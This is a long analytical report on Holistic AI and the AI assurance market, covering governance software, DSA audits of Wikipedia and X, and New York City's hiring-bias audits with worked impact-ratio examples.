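# Holistic AI and the commercial AI audit industry: its record, its competitors and its critics

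## Holistic AI and the market for AI assurance

Holistic AI sells software for keeping track of artificial intelligence inside large organisations. It has also worked as an outside auditor, paid by companies to examine and report on their AI systems. Adriano Koshiyama and Emre Kazim, two researchers who met at University College London, founded it in 2020. Its competitors include software vendors such as Credo AI, consultancies such as ORCAA, and the large accountancy firms. Broadly, they all sell grounds for trusting an AI system, usually to the organisation that built or uses it.

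The AI assurance industry is young, but in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government counted more than 524 companies in the British market, with an estimated 12,500 employees and about £1.01 billion of economic output in 2024. Firms that check other people's systems make up a fairly small part of the market, which also includes companies that sell tools for checking one's own.

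### Assurance, audit, certification and software

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides AI assurance into three activities: measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the measurements against a benchmark, and communicating the result to people who need to know how far they can trust the system. A developer's own staff can do all three.

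An audit is a narrower, structured examination of a system or its operator against stated questions or criteria. A bias audit looks for unfair bias in a system's inputs and outputs. A compliance audit reviews whether an organisation follows its own policies and the law. What a pass means depends on the criteria. A hiring tool can pass an audit that checks only whether it selects men and women at similar rates, and still be bad at picking good employees. This is why the UK government insists on shared technical standards, arguing that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

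Certification goes a step further than an audit. A certifying body confirms that a product, a process or a management system meets a published standard, and issues a certificate. Accreditation is the check on the certifiers, and in Britain a national body called UKAS does it. UKAS has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. (A certificate of that kind tells a buyer that the organisation has sensible procedures. It doesn't tell the buyer whether a particular model is biased.)

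The market also includes governance platforms, software that lists a company's AI systems, records their risks and gathers evidence of compliance. In *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), written for the research firm Frontier, Dion Hinchcliffe considered 46 vendor families and offers and found "AI governance" used for at least four different jobs: running the organisation's AI programme, checking the behaviour of particular models, authorising decisions in live use, and detecting attacks. A product may list every AI system in a company but be able to control only some of them. A complete list is useful to an auditor, but it does not include an auditor's conclusion.

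Companies usually pay for their own assurance, through wages for staff who run internal checks, fees to an auditor or certifying body, and software subscriptions. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) legally requires large online platforms and search engines to pay for audits. Sometimes the company that pays is not the one with the legal duty. Bryq, which makes tests for screening job applicants, hired Holistic AI to audit its product under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Bryq wanted to help customers whom the law might affect and to gain an edge over competitors.

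### First, second and third parties

People in the field sort audits by who does them. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a contractor or business partner examines it at its request, and in a third-party audit, an independent outsider does. The UK government (2021) treated internal and external checks as complements, with the developer looking for bias itself and an outside body testing that work. On this view, the prospect of the outside test may also push the developer to do the internal work properly.

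An outside auditor paid by the company it audits is hard to classify. In *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two European organisations that investigate automated systems, describe the DSA's audits as "second-party audits". Holistic AI, in *The EU's Digital Services Act*, describes them as independent and third-party. Both are describing the same arrangement, in which the platform pays an outside firm, but their labels imply different views on whether an auditor can take the platform's money and remain independent of it. In commercial usage, "third-party" tends to mean only that the auditor is a separate company, which is not enough to make it independent.

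### From auditing algorithms to selling software

Emre Kazim has a doctorate in philosophy and worked in University College London's computer science department. The job there was to develop a multidisciplinary response to AI ethics, according to Holistic AI's *Emre Kazim*. In an early interview with Elliot Leavy, *The Rise of Algorithmic Auditing*, Kazim traced the company's origins to the Cambridge Analytica affair and to reports of algorithms influencing decisions in American criminal justice. The idea of auditing algorithms grew out of work on a national AI certification service. Kazim said its purpose was to create "a public standard that could facilitate trust". At that point, the London startup presented itself as an auditing business.

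Venture capital firms then invested in Holistic AI. Chowdhry (2023), in *Tola Capital*, listed it among nine companies that the third fund of Tola Capital, a Seattle investment firm, had already backed. Mozilla Ventures (2024), the investment arm of the organisation behind the Firefox browser, announced a stake in March 2024 without giving the amount. Mozilla Ventures also co-led a $21 million round for Credo AI, a direct competitor of Holistic AI, bringing Credo AI's total to $41.3 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Credo AI raises $21M to help enterprises deploy AI safely and responsibly*.

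In June 2026, Holistic AI appointed Vahé Torossian, a venture partner at Tola Capital who had spent 31 years at Microsoft, to its board (Holistic AI, 2026). The announcement mentions no new funding and lists eBay, Unilever, the insurer MAPFRE and the drug maker GSK among the company's customers.

Holistic AI now has its headquarters in California, according to AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), a September listing that still names Kazim and Koshiyama as joint chief executives. Among older sources, the catalogue entry for the OECD's *Holistic AI Governance, Risk and Compliance Platform* lists a US headquarters and an office in Palo Alto, and the company issued a press release from San Jose in December 2024. Its own site lists offices in San Francisco and in Bedford Square, London. All the American addresses are in or around the San Francisco Bay Area.

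The company's business also changed, as its work on the New York law shows best. It used to promise an audit and now promises support for one, though the law and the core calculations are the same. *Holistic AI: NYC Bias Audits*, a case study the company contributed to a UK government collection in September 2023, offered a platform "used to conduct independent, impartial audits", backed by the company's own audit team. Under the current offer, described in Holistic AI's *NYC Local Law 144*, customers upload their data, run the analysis and generate the documents, with a note that "You may still need a third-party auditor to sign off."

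Holistic AI still does audits. AI Magazine's 2026 listing includes audits of AI systems among the company's services. The San Jose press release was about an audit of Wikipedia under the DSA, though even there Holistic AI described itself as the maker of a governance platform.

According to Holistic AI's *AI Governance that Accelerates Transformation*, the platform connects to a customer's cloud services and code, finds the AI systems running there, including "shadow AI" that staff have adopted without approval, and lists them in one inventory. It runs more than 40 tests for problems such as bias and invented answers, and links the evidence to the relevant clauses of laws and standards. Holistic AI relies on the EU's AI Act to make its sales case, citing the maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover and the start of the duties for high-risk systems on 2 December 2027.

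Holistic AI's newest product, "Guardian Agents", oversees AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks using other software. It has two types of agent: Sentinel agents watch each action and score it against the customer's policies, and Operative agents can block the action, withdraw the agent's access or shut the agent down. The company promotes the product partly by arguing against auditing. *Guardian Agents* says that traditional governance relies on "after-the-fact audits" and that "Agentic AI moves too fast for that."

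This argument has some merit, because a yearly audit covers a system during one period, and its findings may not apply to an agent that gains access to the payments system the following week. But the customer buys the monitoring software, sets its thresholds and reads its alerts, which makes it a first-party check. Although it may well prevent harm, it gives outsiders little to rely on unless somebody else examines the monitor. In *Architecting AI That Governs AI*, from April 2026, Holistic AI itself lists the reliability of the oversight layer among the things its customers must be able to ensure.

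In June 2026 the research firm Gartner published its first "Magic Quadrant" for AI governance platforms, a chart that places vendors by their ability to execute and the completeness of their vision. IBM's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026* shows thirteen vendors, including Credo AI and large companies such as SAP and ServiceNow. Holistic AI was the only "Challenger", Gartner's term for a vendor stronger on execution than on vision. Holistic AI reports that Gartner puts current spending on these platforms at roughly $492 million and expects it to exceed $1 billion by 2030. The company calls its placing "independent validation", but in a notice that Holistic AI (2026) reprinted in its July newsletter, Gartner describes its publications as opinions that readers should not take as statements of fact.

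### How a Holistic AI audit works

The fullest description of the audit method comes from another case study that the company supplied to the UK government's site in September 2023, *Holistic AI: Audits*. Because the company is describing its own service, the case study is weak evidence of how well the audits work, though it is good evidence of what the company offers. The work has four stages.

1. **Triage.** The auditors and the client document the system: what it is for, what type of AI it uses, what goes in and what comes out. From this the auditors assign a risk level between high and low.
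2. **Assessment.** The auditors test the system in one or more of five risk areas.
3. **Mitigation.** They recommend ways to lower the risks. Some are changes to the system, and others concern documentation or who answers for it.
4. **Assurance.** If the results and the fixes satisfy them, the auditors declare that the system conforms to standards, practices or regulations fixed in advance. They can also do so conditionally, with some of the fixes still outstanding.

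The five areas cover different risks. Bias is the risk that an AI system treats people or groups unfairly, and the OECD catalogue entry lists three causes: poor training data, use in a setting the system doesn't suit, and weak inference by the model. Privacy is the risk that the system leaks personal or sensitive data. Efficacy is the risk that it does its job badly. Robustness is the risk that it fails when conditions change or somebody attacks it. Explainability is the risk that developers and users can't understand why it produced a given output.

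The client chooses which of the five risk areas the auditors examine, and how deeply. It can buy a wide audit across all five or what the UK government's case study calls a "deep, narrow audit" of a single risk. This is reasonable as a service, since a company worried about discrimination in hiring may not need a test of adversarial attacks. But it limits what anyone else can conclude from knowing that a system was audited. "Holistic AI audited this system" might mean five sets of tests or one, and a clean result on bias doesn't show whether the system is robust. The areas also interact, as the OECD entry acknowledges. Deleting applicants' ethnicity from a dataset protects their privacy but makes bias much harder to measure, so auditors examining only privacy could approve a change that they would question if they also examined bias.

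Two other features of the method affect how far its results can be trusted. Holistic AI recommends fixes and then judges the system that contains them. The depth of its work also depends on how much access the client gives, which the company acknowledges as a limitation. This problem is common in AI auditing. The UK government's roadmap reports that audited firms may withhold information to protect commercial secrets or because they are unaware of the risks.

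When a law sets the questions an audit must answer, the client has less choice about what the audit covers but keeps some influence over the report's wording. In the 2023 account of its New York audits, Holistic AI told clients that they could "shape how [their system] is presented in the report", and said this was so that products would be described accurately.

### How the competitors make their money

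Credo AI is the closest match to Holistic AI's current business. It sells a registry of AI uses, models and suppliers, risk scoring, ready-made sets of policies and controls, and an advisory service. In September 2026 Credo AI added AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, to its platform. The standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that insures agents. Businesses can check an agent against it before trusting the agent with customers or money. Credo AI advertises the addition as "a stronger path to independent audit". Customers use the software to collect evidence that they meet the standard, but the audit is a separate step.

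ORCAA is the consultancy of Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. It sells audits and advice. The client receives the report, so what the public learns depends a good deal on what the client releases. Its best-known client is HireVue, which makes hiring software.

The accountancy firms sell both advice and audits. The UK government describes professional services firms as offering assurance "as a service", which includes helping clients set up good governance. The accountancy firms have long experience of giving formal opinions on other companies' accounts, but the criteria for AI are far less settled. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the English accountants' professional body, notes that questions remain about what good AI assurance looks like, even though firms already sell it.

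A few companies mainly sell audits. One of them, BABL AI, tells clients in *Digital Services Act Audit* that it publishes its audit criteria and method along with the public summary. Readers can then see which questions the auditor asked, which is important when the scope of an audit is negotiable.

| Seller | What it sells | Who sees the result | Does it also audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic AI | Governance software; audits | The customer; the public where a law requires it | Yes, though its New York product now leaves sign-off to others |
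| Credo AI | Governance software; advice | The customer, and anyone it shows the evidence to | Its AIUC-1 offer prepares customers for a separate audit |
| ORCAA | Audits and advice | The client, which may publish | Yes |
| Accountancy firms | Advice and audits | The client; the public for DSA audits | Yes |
| BABL AI | Audits | The client; the public through a summary | Yes |

Buyers have little help in telling good work from bad in any of these rows. The UK government found the quality of assurance on the market "currently unclear", and none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. The government considered certifying individual auditors, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting whole firms. It judged the market too immature for the last two, partly because certifying a process can suggest a consensus on method that doesn't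 exist yet. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, published in June 2026 by the technology trade association techUK, describes how the work on individual auditors has gone to a consortium in which BCS, the computing profession's chartered body, leads on professional standards. The consortium's first tasks include a voluntary code of ethics.

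## What published audits of Wikipedia and other platforms show

Companies that pay for an AI audit usually decide who can read it, so outsiders can seldom compare auditors' work. But since 2024 the Digital Services Act has required platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish a yearly audit report. Holistic AI wrote one of the first nineteen reports, which covered Wikipedia.

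These audits test whether a platform obeys the law. Most of the questions concern matters such as complaint handling, translated terms of use and labels on advertisements. Only a few concern algorithms, so the reports provide little evidence of how well anyone can test an AI model. They are, however, good evidence of how auditors behave when the company they are auditing pays them.

### What Article 37 requires

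Under Article 37 of the DSA, the auditor checks whether the platform has met its legal duties. A central duty is to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which, according to the European Ombudsman, include the spread of illegal content and disinformation, and harm to fundamental rights, elections and minors. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It must also publish a reply to the auditor's recommendations, with reasons for any it rejects.

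Under the independence rules, an auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the twelve months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the twelve months after. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The platform still chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and can hire a different auditor the following year. The rules also allow a software company to audit platforms that don't buy its related services, and to use what it learns from audits to shape its products, as Holistic AI has said it does.

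The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each obligation. "Positive with comments" means that the platform complied but could do better. An auditor who can't get enough evidence issues a disclaimer of opinion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. In the second round, all five of Google's audited services received negative overall opinions, although Google reported that its auditor, EY, had found them compliant with 331 of 352 obligations. The conclusions on individual obligations are therefore much more informative than the overall opinion.

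### Wikipedia's first audit

The Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that runs Wikipedia, hired Holistic AI for the first round of audits. *Responsibilities and liabilities as a "Very Large Online Platform"*, an article by Bri, HaeB and colleagues in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reported the result as a pass with reservations about the terms of use.

The DSA requires a very large platform to publish its terms in the official languages of the member states it serves. Holistic AI found that the Foundation fell short of this for Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Greece, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Romania. It classed this as "non-material" non-compliance, meaning too minor to make the conclusion negative. The auditors asked the Foundation to take control of all the translations, some of which came from volunteers, because an unofficial translation can accidentally change the meaning.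 They also wanted contact details in the terms themselves, not on linked pages, and recommended separate terms for the EU that don't refer to non-EU laws.

The Foundation agreed to make the contact details easy to find and to review its terms to make them "less US-centric". It didn't promise separate EU terms, which Bri and colleagues read as a rebuff. In a statement accompanying Holistic AI's announcement, Jacob Rogers, a Foundation lawyer, thanked the auditors for talking to volunteers and for interpreting the DSA in a way that let the audit finish early. His remark suggests that Holistic AI was willing to interpret the law, which the accountancy firms mostly avoided, though a client's thanks don't prove that the audit was good.

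KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) compared all nineteen reports and found that only Wikipedia's contained no negative conclusion. KPMG competes with Holistic AI, since it audited TikTok and AliExpress in the same round, but it worked from public reports, so anyone can check its counts.

Wikipedia's clean result has innocent explanations. It has no advertising or marketplace, so whole groups of duties that other platforms can fail don't apply to it. The European Commission, which enforces the Act, also seems to have had fewer concerns about it. Dimi and Michele, writing for the advocacy group Wikimedia Europe in late 2024, noted that the Commission had sent requests for information to every platform in the first group except Wikipedia.

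Holistic AI may also have set a lenient threshold. It did not reach a negative conclusion over a gap in terms and conditions that affected eight countries, although such gaps were among the most common reasons for negative conclusions in audits of other platforms. This is only weak evidence, because the other platforms' gaps may have been worse.

KPMG also found that seventeen of the nineteen audits followed ISAE 3000, and that the reports on Wikipedia and X did not. ISAE 3000 is the accountancy profession's international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial accounts. It requires auditors to plan around the risk of serious non-compliance, follow ethical and quality rules, and gather enough evidence for "reasonable assurance", which means a high level of confidence short of certainty. It doesn't cover how to interpret the DSA or how fast a platform has to answer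 a complaint.

KPMG thought it unclear what standard Holistic AI and X's auditor, FTI Consulting, had used instead. The complaint is fair, because without a named standard a reader can't easily tell how much evidence the auditor considered enough, though it also suits KPMG's interests as an accountancy firm. The two reports outside the standard otherwise had little in common. Wikipedia's had no negative conclusions, while X's was the only report with negative conclusions on systemic risk.

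### Wikipedia's second audit

Wikipedia went from having the fewest negative audit conclusions to having the highest share of them a year later, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers 23 platforms and search engines.

| Conclusions on single obligations | All platforms, 2024 | All platforms, 2025 | Wikipedia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
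| Positive | 72% | 79% | 35% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% | 42% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% | 23% |

Holistic AI probably audited Wikipedia both times, so the simplest explanation, a new auditor, is probably wrong. John Albert, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory, reported in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that of the nineteen platforms with two rounds of reports, only AliExpress and X had changed auditors. He based this on what he called a cursory look at the new reports. KPMG doesn't name Wikipedia's auditor, and Holistic AI's own case study, *Auditing Wikipedia Under the Digital Services Act*, covers only the 2024 audit.

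KPMG's way of counting probably explains part of the 23%. Most auditors gave a separate conclusion on each numbered paragraph of an article. Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion per article, and KPMG applied it to every obligation under that article. Article 41, on a platform's compliance staff, has seven paragraphs. If a platform with fifty obligations broke one of those seven, 2% of its conclusions would be negative on a paragraph-by-paragraph count. If its auditor marked the whole article negative, KPMG would count all seven as negative, which is 14%.

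The method can also make a platform look better than it is. Stripchat, an adult webcam site, was the only other platform with opinions by article, and all of them were positive. Wikipedia's short list of duties probably adds to the distortion, since each failure makes up a larger share of the total. But the counting method can't explain why Wikipedia went from no negative opinions in 2024 to several in 2025. Either at least one article that passed in 2024 failed in 2025, or the auditor judged an article it hadn't judged before.

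The second possibility is plausible because auditors could test more in the second year. During the first round, the Commission hadn't yet published its list of bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms, so auditors had little to examine. In the second, between 5% and 10% of platforms received negative conclusions on dispute settlement. The share with negative conclusions on "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle first, rose from zero to 23%. Some of Wikipedia's negatives may well come from these duties. None can come from the EU's hate-speech code, which also entered the audits that year, because Wikipedia isn't one of the seven platforms that signed it.

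The remaining explanations are worse compliance or a stricter auditor. Negative conclusions nearly halved across all platforms, so auditors in general don't seem to have become stricter, although one firm might have. The two explanations can also overlap. An auditor might excuse a missing translation in the first year of a new law, but reasonably refuse to a year later if nobody had fixed it.

KPMG's comparisons don't show which of these explanations matters most, but they make it hard to argue that Holistic AI simply tells clients what they want to hear. If Holistic AI did the second audit, it gave the same paying client the cleanest report of one year and, by KPMG's count, the report with the largest share of failures the next year.

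The third round covers 2025–26, and if it follows the timetable of the first two, its reports will come out in late November and early December 2026. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in Compact, KPMG staff expected these audits to cover considerably more. Auditors would also have to examine a code of conduct on disinformation, for the platforms that signed it, and new rules on researchers' access to data. They could use the Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on protecting children as benchmarks. For Wikipedia, the most useful check is whether it again fails the DSA articles it failed in 2025.

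### What the accountancy firms left out

The accountancy firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out seventeen of the first nineteen audits. Daniel Holznagel read most of the reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found them repetitive and unambitious. He made five criticisms, using EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube as his main examples. The criticisms are therefore little evidence of whether Holistic AI's work is good or bad.

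EY gave no conclusion on fourteen provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six provisions for TikTok, because the Commission was investigating the platforms. Holznagel found nothing in Article 37 that permits auditors to withhold a conclusion for that reason. EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so a lack of cooperation does not explain its missing conclusions.

An auditor has to decide what "timely" means before judging whether a platform acts in a "timely" way. EY copied the wording of the law into its report as the audit criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. Its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, excluded "opinions of legal interpretation". Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours, and "frequently" posting illegal content as seven violations in a year, after which it blocked the user for 24 hours. Holznagel found no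 case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

The Commission's rules are partly responsible, since they require auditors to base their criteria on information from the platform, including its benchmarks. Holznagel argued that this can only mean using compatible measurements. Otherwise the auditor only checks the platform against its own reading of the law. This seems right, although auditors would then have to take a position on questions that no court has yet settled.

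EY tested whether Facebook acknowledges reports of illegal content by inspecting one submission and confirming that a receipt went out. Holznagel wanted auditors to send large numbers of test reports and measure the response, as happened under an earlier German law. KPMG's figures show that 79.5% of the first-round procedures were wholly or partly "substantive". That doesn't mean the testing was extensive, because accountants use the word for any direct check of what happened, as opposed to a check of the company's internal controls, and looking at one receipt would count.

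More ambitious testing might have changed some conclusions. The DSA obliges platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't keep this setting on after users chose it, but EY didn't mention the problem.

EY inspected the criteria YouTube used to score its systemic risks. Holznagel saw no sign that EY had questioned the criteria or formed its own view of the risks. Albert reviewed all nineteen reports and similarly concluded that the auditors mostly checked that a documented process existed and that the paperwork matched the law's formal requirements.

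**Algorithms.** This criticism matters most for AI auditing, because the largest auditors withheld assurance on the part of the job that most resembles an AI audit. In its YouTube report, EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", on the grounds that algorithms can contain bias and may not work as intended. Holznagel pointed out that these risks are a reason to examine the algorithms. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain statements similar to EY's.

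In the second round, KPMG counted no negative conclusions on the two articles about recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what a user sees. The year before, between 13% and 25% of conclusions were negative, depending on the paragraph. But these articles only require a platform to explain the main factors behind its recommendations and to let users influence them or avoid profiling. A platform could satisfy both while its algorithm promoted harmful material.

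### X replaces its auditor

FTI Consulting, a business advisory firm, audited X in the first round, and Holznagel cited its audit as a better example. FTI ran readability tests on X's terms and published the benchmark. It also gave conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating.

Some of these were damaging. FTI concluded that X hadn't properly analysed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X told FTI that a separate assessment of data risks existed but didn't produce it. X also has a policy of leaving some borderline posts up while limiting their reach. It had treated this purely as a safeguard, and FTI thought it should have considered whether the policy created risks too. (X may simply have complied less well than other platforms, as Holznagel acknowledged, so FTI's strictness needn't explain all of the difference.)

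X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It cited the open investigation, uncertainty about the law, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It hired the accountancy firm BDO for the second round.

*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), by BDO, covers 75 requirements. BDO gave a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51 of them. For another 14, no relevant case had come up during the year, so BDO checked only the design of X's processes. It gave no conclusion on the remaining 10, which the Commission was investigating. These included the systemic-risk duties on which FTI had found against X. Like EY, BDO left X responsible for interpreting the law and setting benchmarks.

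BDO's overall opinion of X remained negative even though it no longer reached a negative conclusion on any specific requirement. BDO explained that without the ten gaps the opinion would have been "positive with comments". Facebook and Instagram had the same problem, and their auditor gave no overall opinion.

BDO withheld conclusions for lack of evidence. The Commission's proceedings suggested that X might be breaking the law, but BDO said it hadn't seen enough of the Commission's reasoning or criteria to identify all the risks or design adequate tests. This follows the position of the European Contact Group, an industry body to which BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong. Albert suspects that another motive is fear of legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts an auditor.

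The evidence argument is reasonable for positive conclusions, because an auditor who clears a platform could look foolish, or worse, if the Commission turns out to have proof of a violation. It is much weaker for negative ones. When X couldn't show FTI a risk assessment that X said existed, FTI could record the failure regardless of what evidence the Commission held.

The sequence is consistent with the worry that a client can replace a critical auditor with an easier one, but Albert doesn't show why X made the change. The DSA doesn't require a platform to keep its auditor, and some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. The effect on the public record is clearer, because the ten rules that BDO hadn't judged included those on X's public archive of advertisements. In December 2025, shortly after the second-round reports came out, the Commission fined X €120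 million, partly for defects in that archive.

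## What studies of New York's hiring-bias audits found

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a much narrower audit than the DSA does. The auditor uses records of how a hiring tool treated applicants to calculate how often it favoured each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then reports the comparison. The audits all use the same basic calculation, which should make them easier to compare than the platform reports, but researchers have struggled to find them, and the ones they found often leave out many applicants.

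### What the law requires

The city council passed the law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. It applies to automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. As Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) explain in *Null Compliance*, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool.

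An employer covered by the law must have its hiring tool audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The companies that make the tools have no duties under the law, although they usually hold the data and sometimes commission the audit themselves, as Bryq did.

The auditor must be independent, which Wright and colleagues describe as having no financial stake in the employer or in the outcome. Holistic AI's glossary defines an independent auditor more strictly, as one with "no prior ties to the employer or AEDT vendor" (AEDT is the law's abbreviation for these tools). Read literally, that would rule out auditing the same client two years running, but repeat audits are normal. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every published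 audit they could find and identified 13 sets of reports covering both 2023 and 2024. Almost all were by the same auditor in both years, and three of the 13 were Holistic AI's. As under the DSA, the company that needs the audit chooses and pays the auditor.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits. The city illustrates the audit calculation in *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, part of the Rules of the City of New York, with an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In that example, Asian women reach the higher scores only a third as often as the best-performing groups. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

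### What an impact ratio measures

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and a tool selects 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rates are 100/200 = 0.50 for men and 60/150 = 0.40 for women. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get its impact ratio, which is 1.00 for men and 0.40/0.50 = 0.80 for women. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women.

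NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) explains that the city took this method from federal guidelines on employee selection. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and a ratio on either side of 0.80 doesn't determine whether an employer has broken the law. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.80, and it would have been 0.79 if the tool had selected one fewer of them. Holistic AI has warned that the rule produces false alarms when samples are small.

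A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.00 for every large group, so a good ratio doesn't show that a tool is good. The ratio also doesn't show whether equally qualified men and women got the same result, or what the recruiters did afterwards. The required calculations leave out age and disability.

### The trouble with the median

Many tools only score applicants and leave the employer to choose the cutoff. For these tools, the city's rule requires the auditor to find the median score of all applicants and treat everyone above it as selected. A group's "scoring rate" is the share of its members who score above that median, and the auditor compares scoring rates in the same way as selection rates.

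Holistic AI's own researchers criticised this method two months before the city adopted it. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), a team of four that included the company's co-founder Adriano Koshiyama, argued in *Local Law 144* that one cut-off can't show how a tool treats people across the whole range of scores. (They thought that the city's first draft, which compared average scores, was worse.)

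In one of their examples, two groups' scores both centre on 50 but have different spreads. Suppose the standard deviations are 6 and 14. Half of each group scores above 50, so the audit would report an impact ratio of 1.00 at the median, meaning no disparity. But an employer that interviews only people scoring above 64 would take about 16% of the second group and 1% of the first, a ratio of about 0.06.

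The team then tested the method on 77,460 real candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten scoring models and used a cut-off of 50 out of 100. They checked each model for disparities by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In four of these, the median and the real cut-off gave different results under the four-fifths rule for at least one group. In three of the four, a disparity appeared at the real cut-off but not at the median. For people of two or more races, for example, one model had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the real cut-off. In the fourth, the disparity appeared only at the median. All the data came from one company, so the test shows that the problem occurs with real candidates but not how common it is.

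Filippi and colleagues proposed two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other measures the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.80. Neither is enough on its own. For the group just mentioned, the average was 0.83, which would still look acceptable, but the share was 0.65, which would not. They recommended reporting several measures and using the employer's real cut-off if there is one.

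The city went ahead with the median, and Holistic AI then sold audits that used it, as the law required. But the city's rule lists what an audit must contain "at a minimum", so any auditor who thinks the median is inadequate can add a better measure.

### The audits Holistic AI sold

Holistic AI's listing on the software review site G2 advertised a "full audit within two weeks of receiving your data". That is plausible, because the law doesn't require anyone to examine the model, and an auditor can meet the minimum with a spreadsheet of past results. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

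Clients received more information than the public. According to the case study on the UK government's site, Holistic AI wrote a summary for publication and a longer internal report, and offered to review the client's controls against bias as an optional extra. As in its other audits, it also made recommendations, including to the job-search marketplace Hired, according to the case study *Hired achieves NYC Bias Audit compliance with Holistic AI*.

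In May 2024 Holistic AI (2024) announced that products made by Sense, a recruitment software company, "Pass Bias Audit", although the law does not define a passing result. Gerchick and colleagues quote a stronger claim by Sense, that the audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". They found no public figures for the number of applicants in each group.

Holistic AI's later *Summary of Results for Sense's Chatbot* (July 2024) did include those figures. The chatbot interviews job candidates. The main results were as follows.

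| Group | Records | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9,678 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Men | 4,237 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1,069 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| White | 1,615 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Black or African American | 4,734 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Two or more races | 383 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Asian | 757 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 28 | 0.93 | Not given |
| Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | 21 | 0.81 | Not given |

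These results are excellent by the four-fifths rule, but "selected" has an odd meaning. After each conversation the chatbot labels the candidate's sentiment, and Holistic AI counted "positive" and "neutral" as selected and "negative" as rejected. The chatbot can also screen candidates by rules that employers set, but the report has no separate figures for that.

When nearly everyone passes, the impact ratio can't fall far. Asian candidates got the negative label roughly three times as often as Hispanic candidates (about 10% against 3%), yet the impact ratio was still high, at 0.94.

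The figures on race also cover fewer than half of the records. Sense supplied 20,203 records from 11 agencies, and Holistic AI removed 6,174 with missing values, leaving 14,029. The groups in the race and ethnicity table total only 8,607, and Holistic AI does not explain the difference. The people missing from that table seem to have done worse. Around 90% of all the men and women got a favourable label, but around 94% of those with a recorded ethnicity did, so the rate for the rest must have been near 84%. Holistic AI now advises customers to track unknown values explicitly and "Never drop rows silently".

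The report ends with a disclaimer that it "may not be relied on by any person, other than an Addressee". Consultants often limit their liability this way, but the law makes employers publish these summaries so that job applicants, who are not addressees, can use them.

### How many employers published anything

To find out what an ordinary job seeker would see, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

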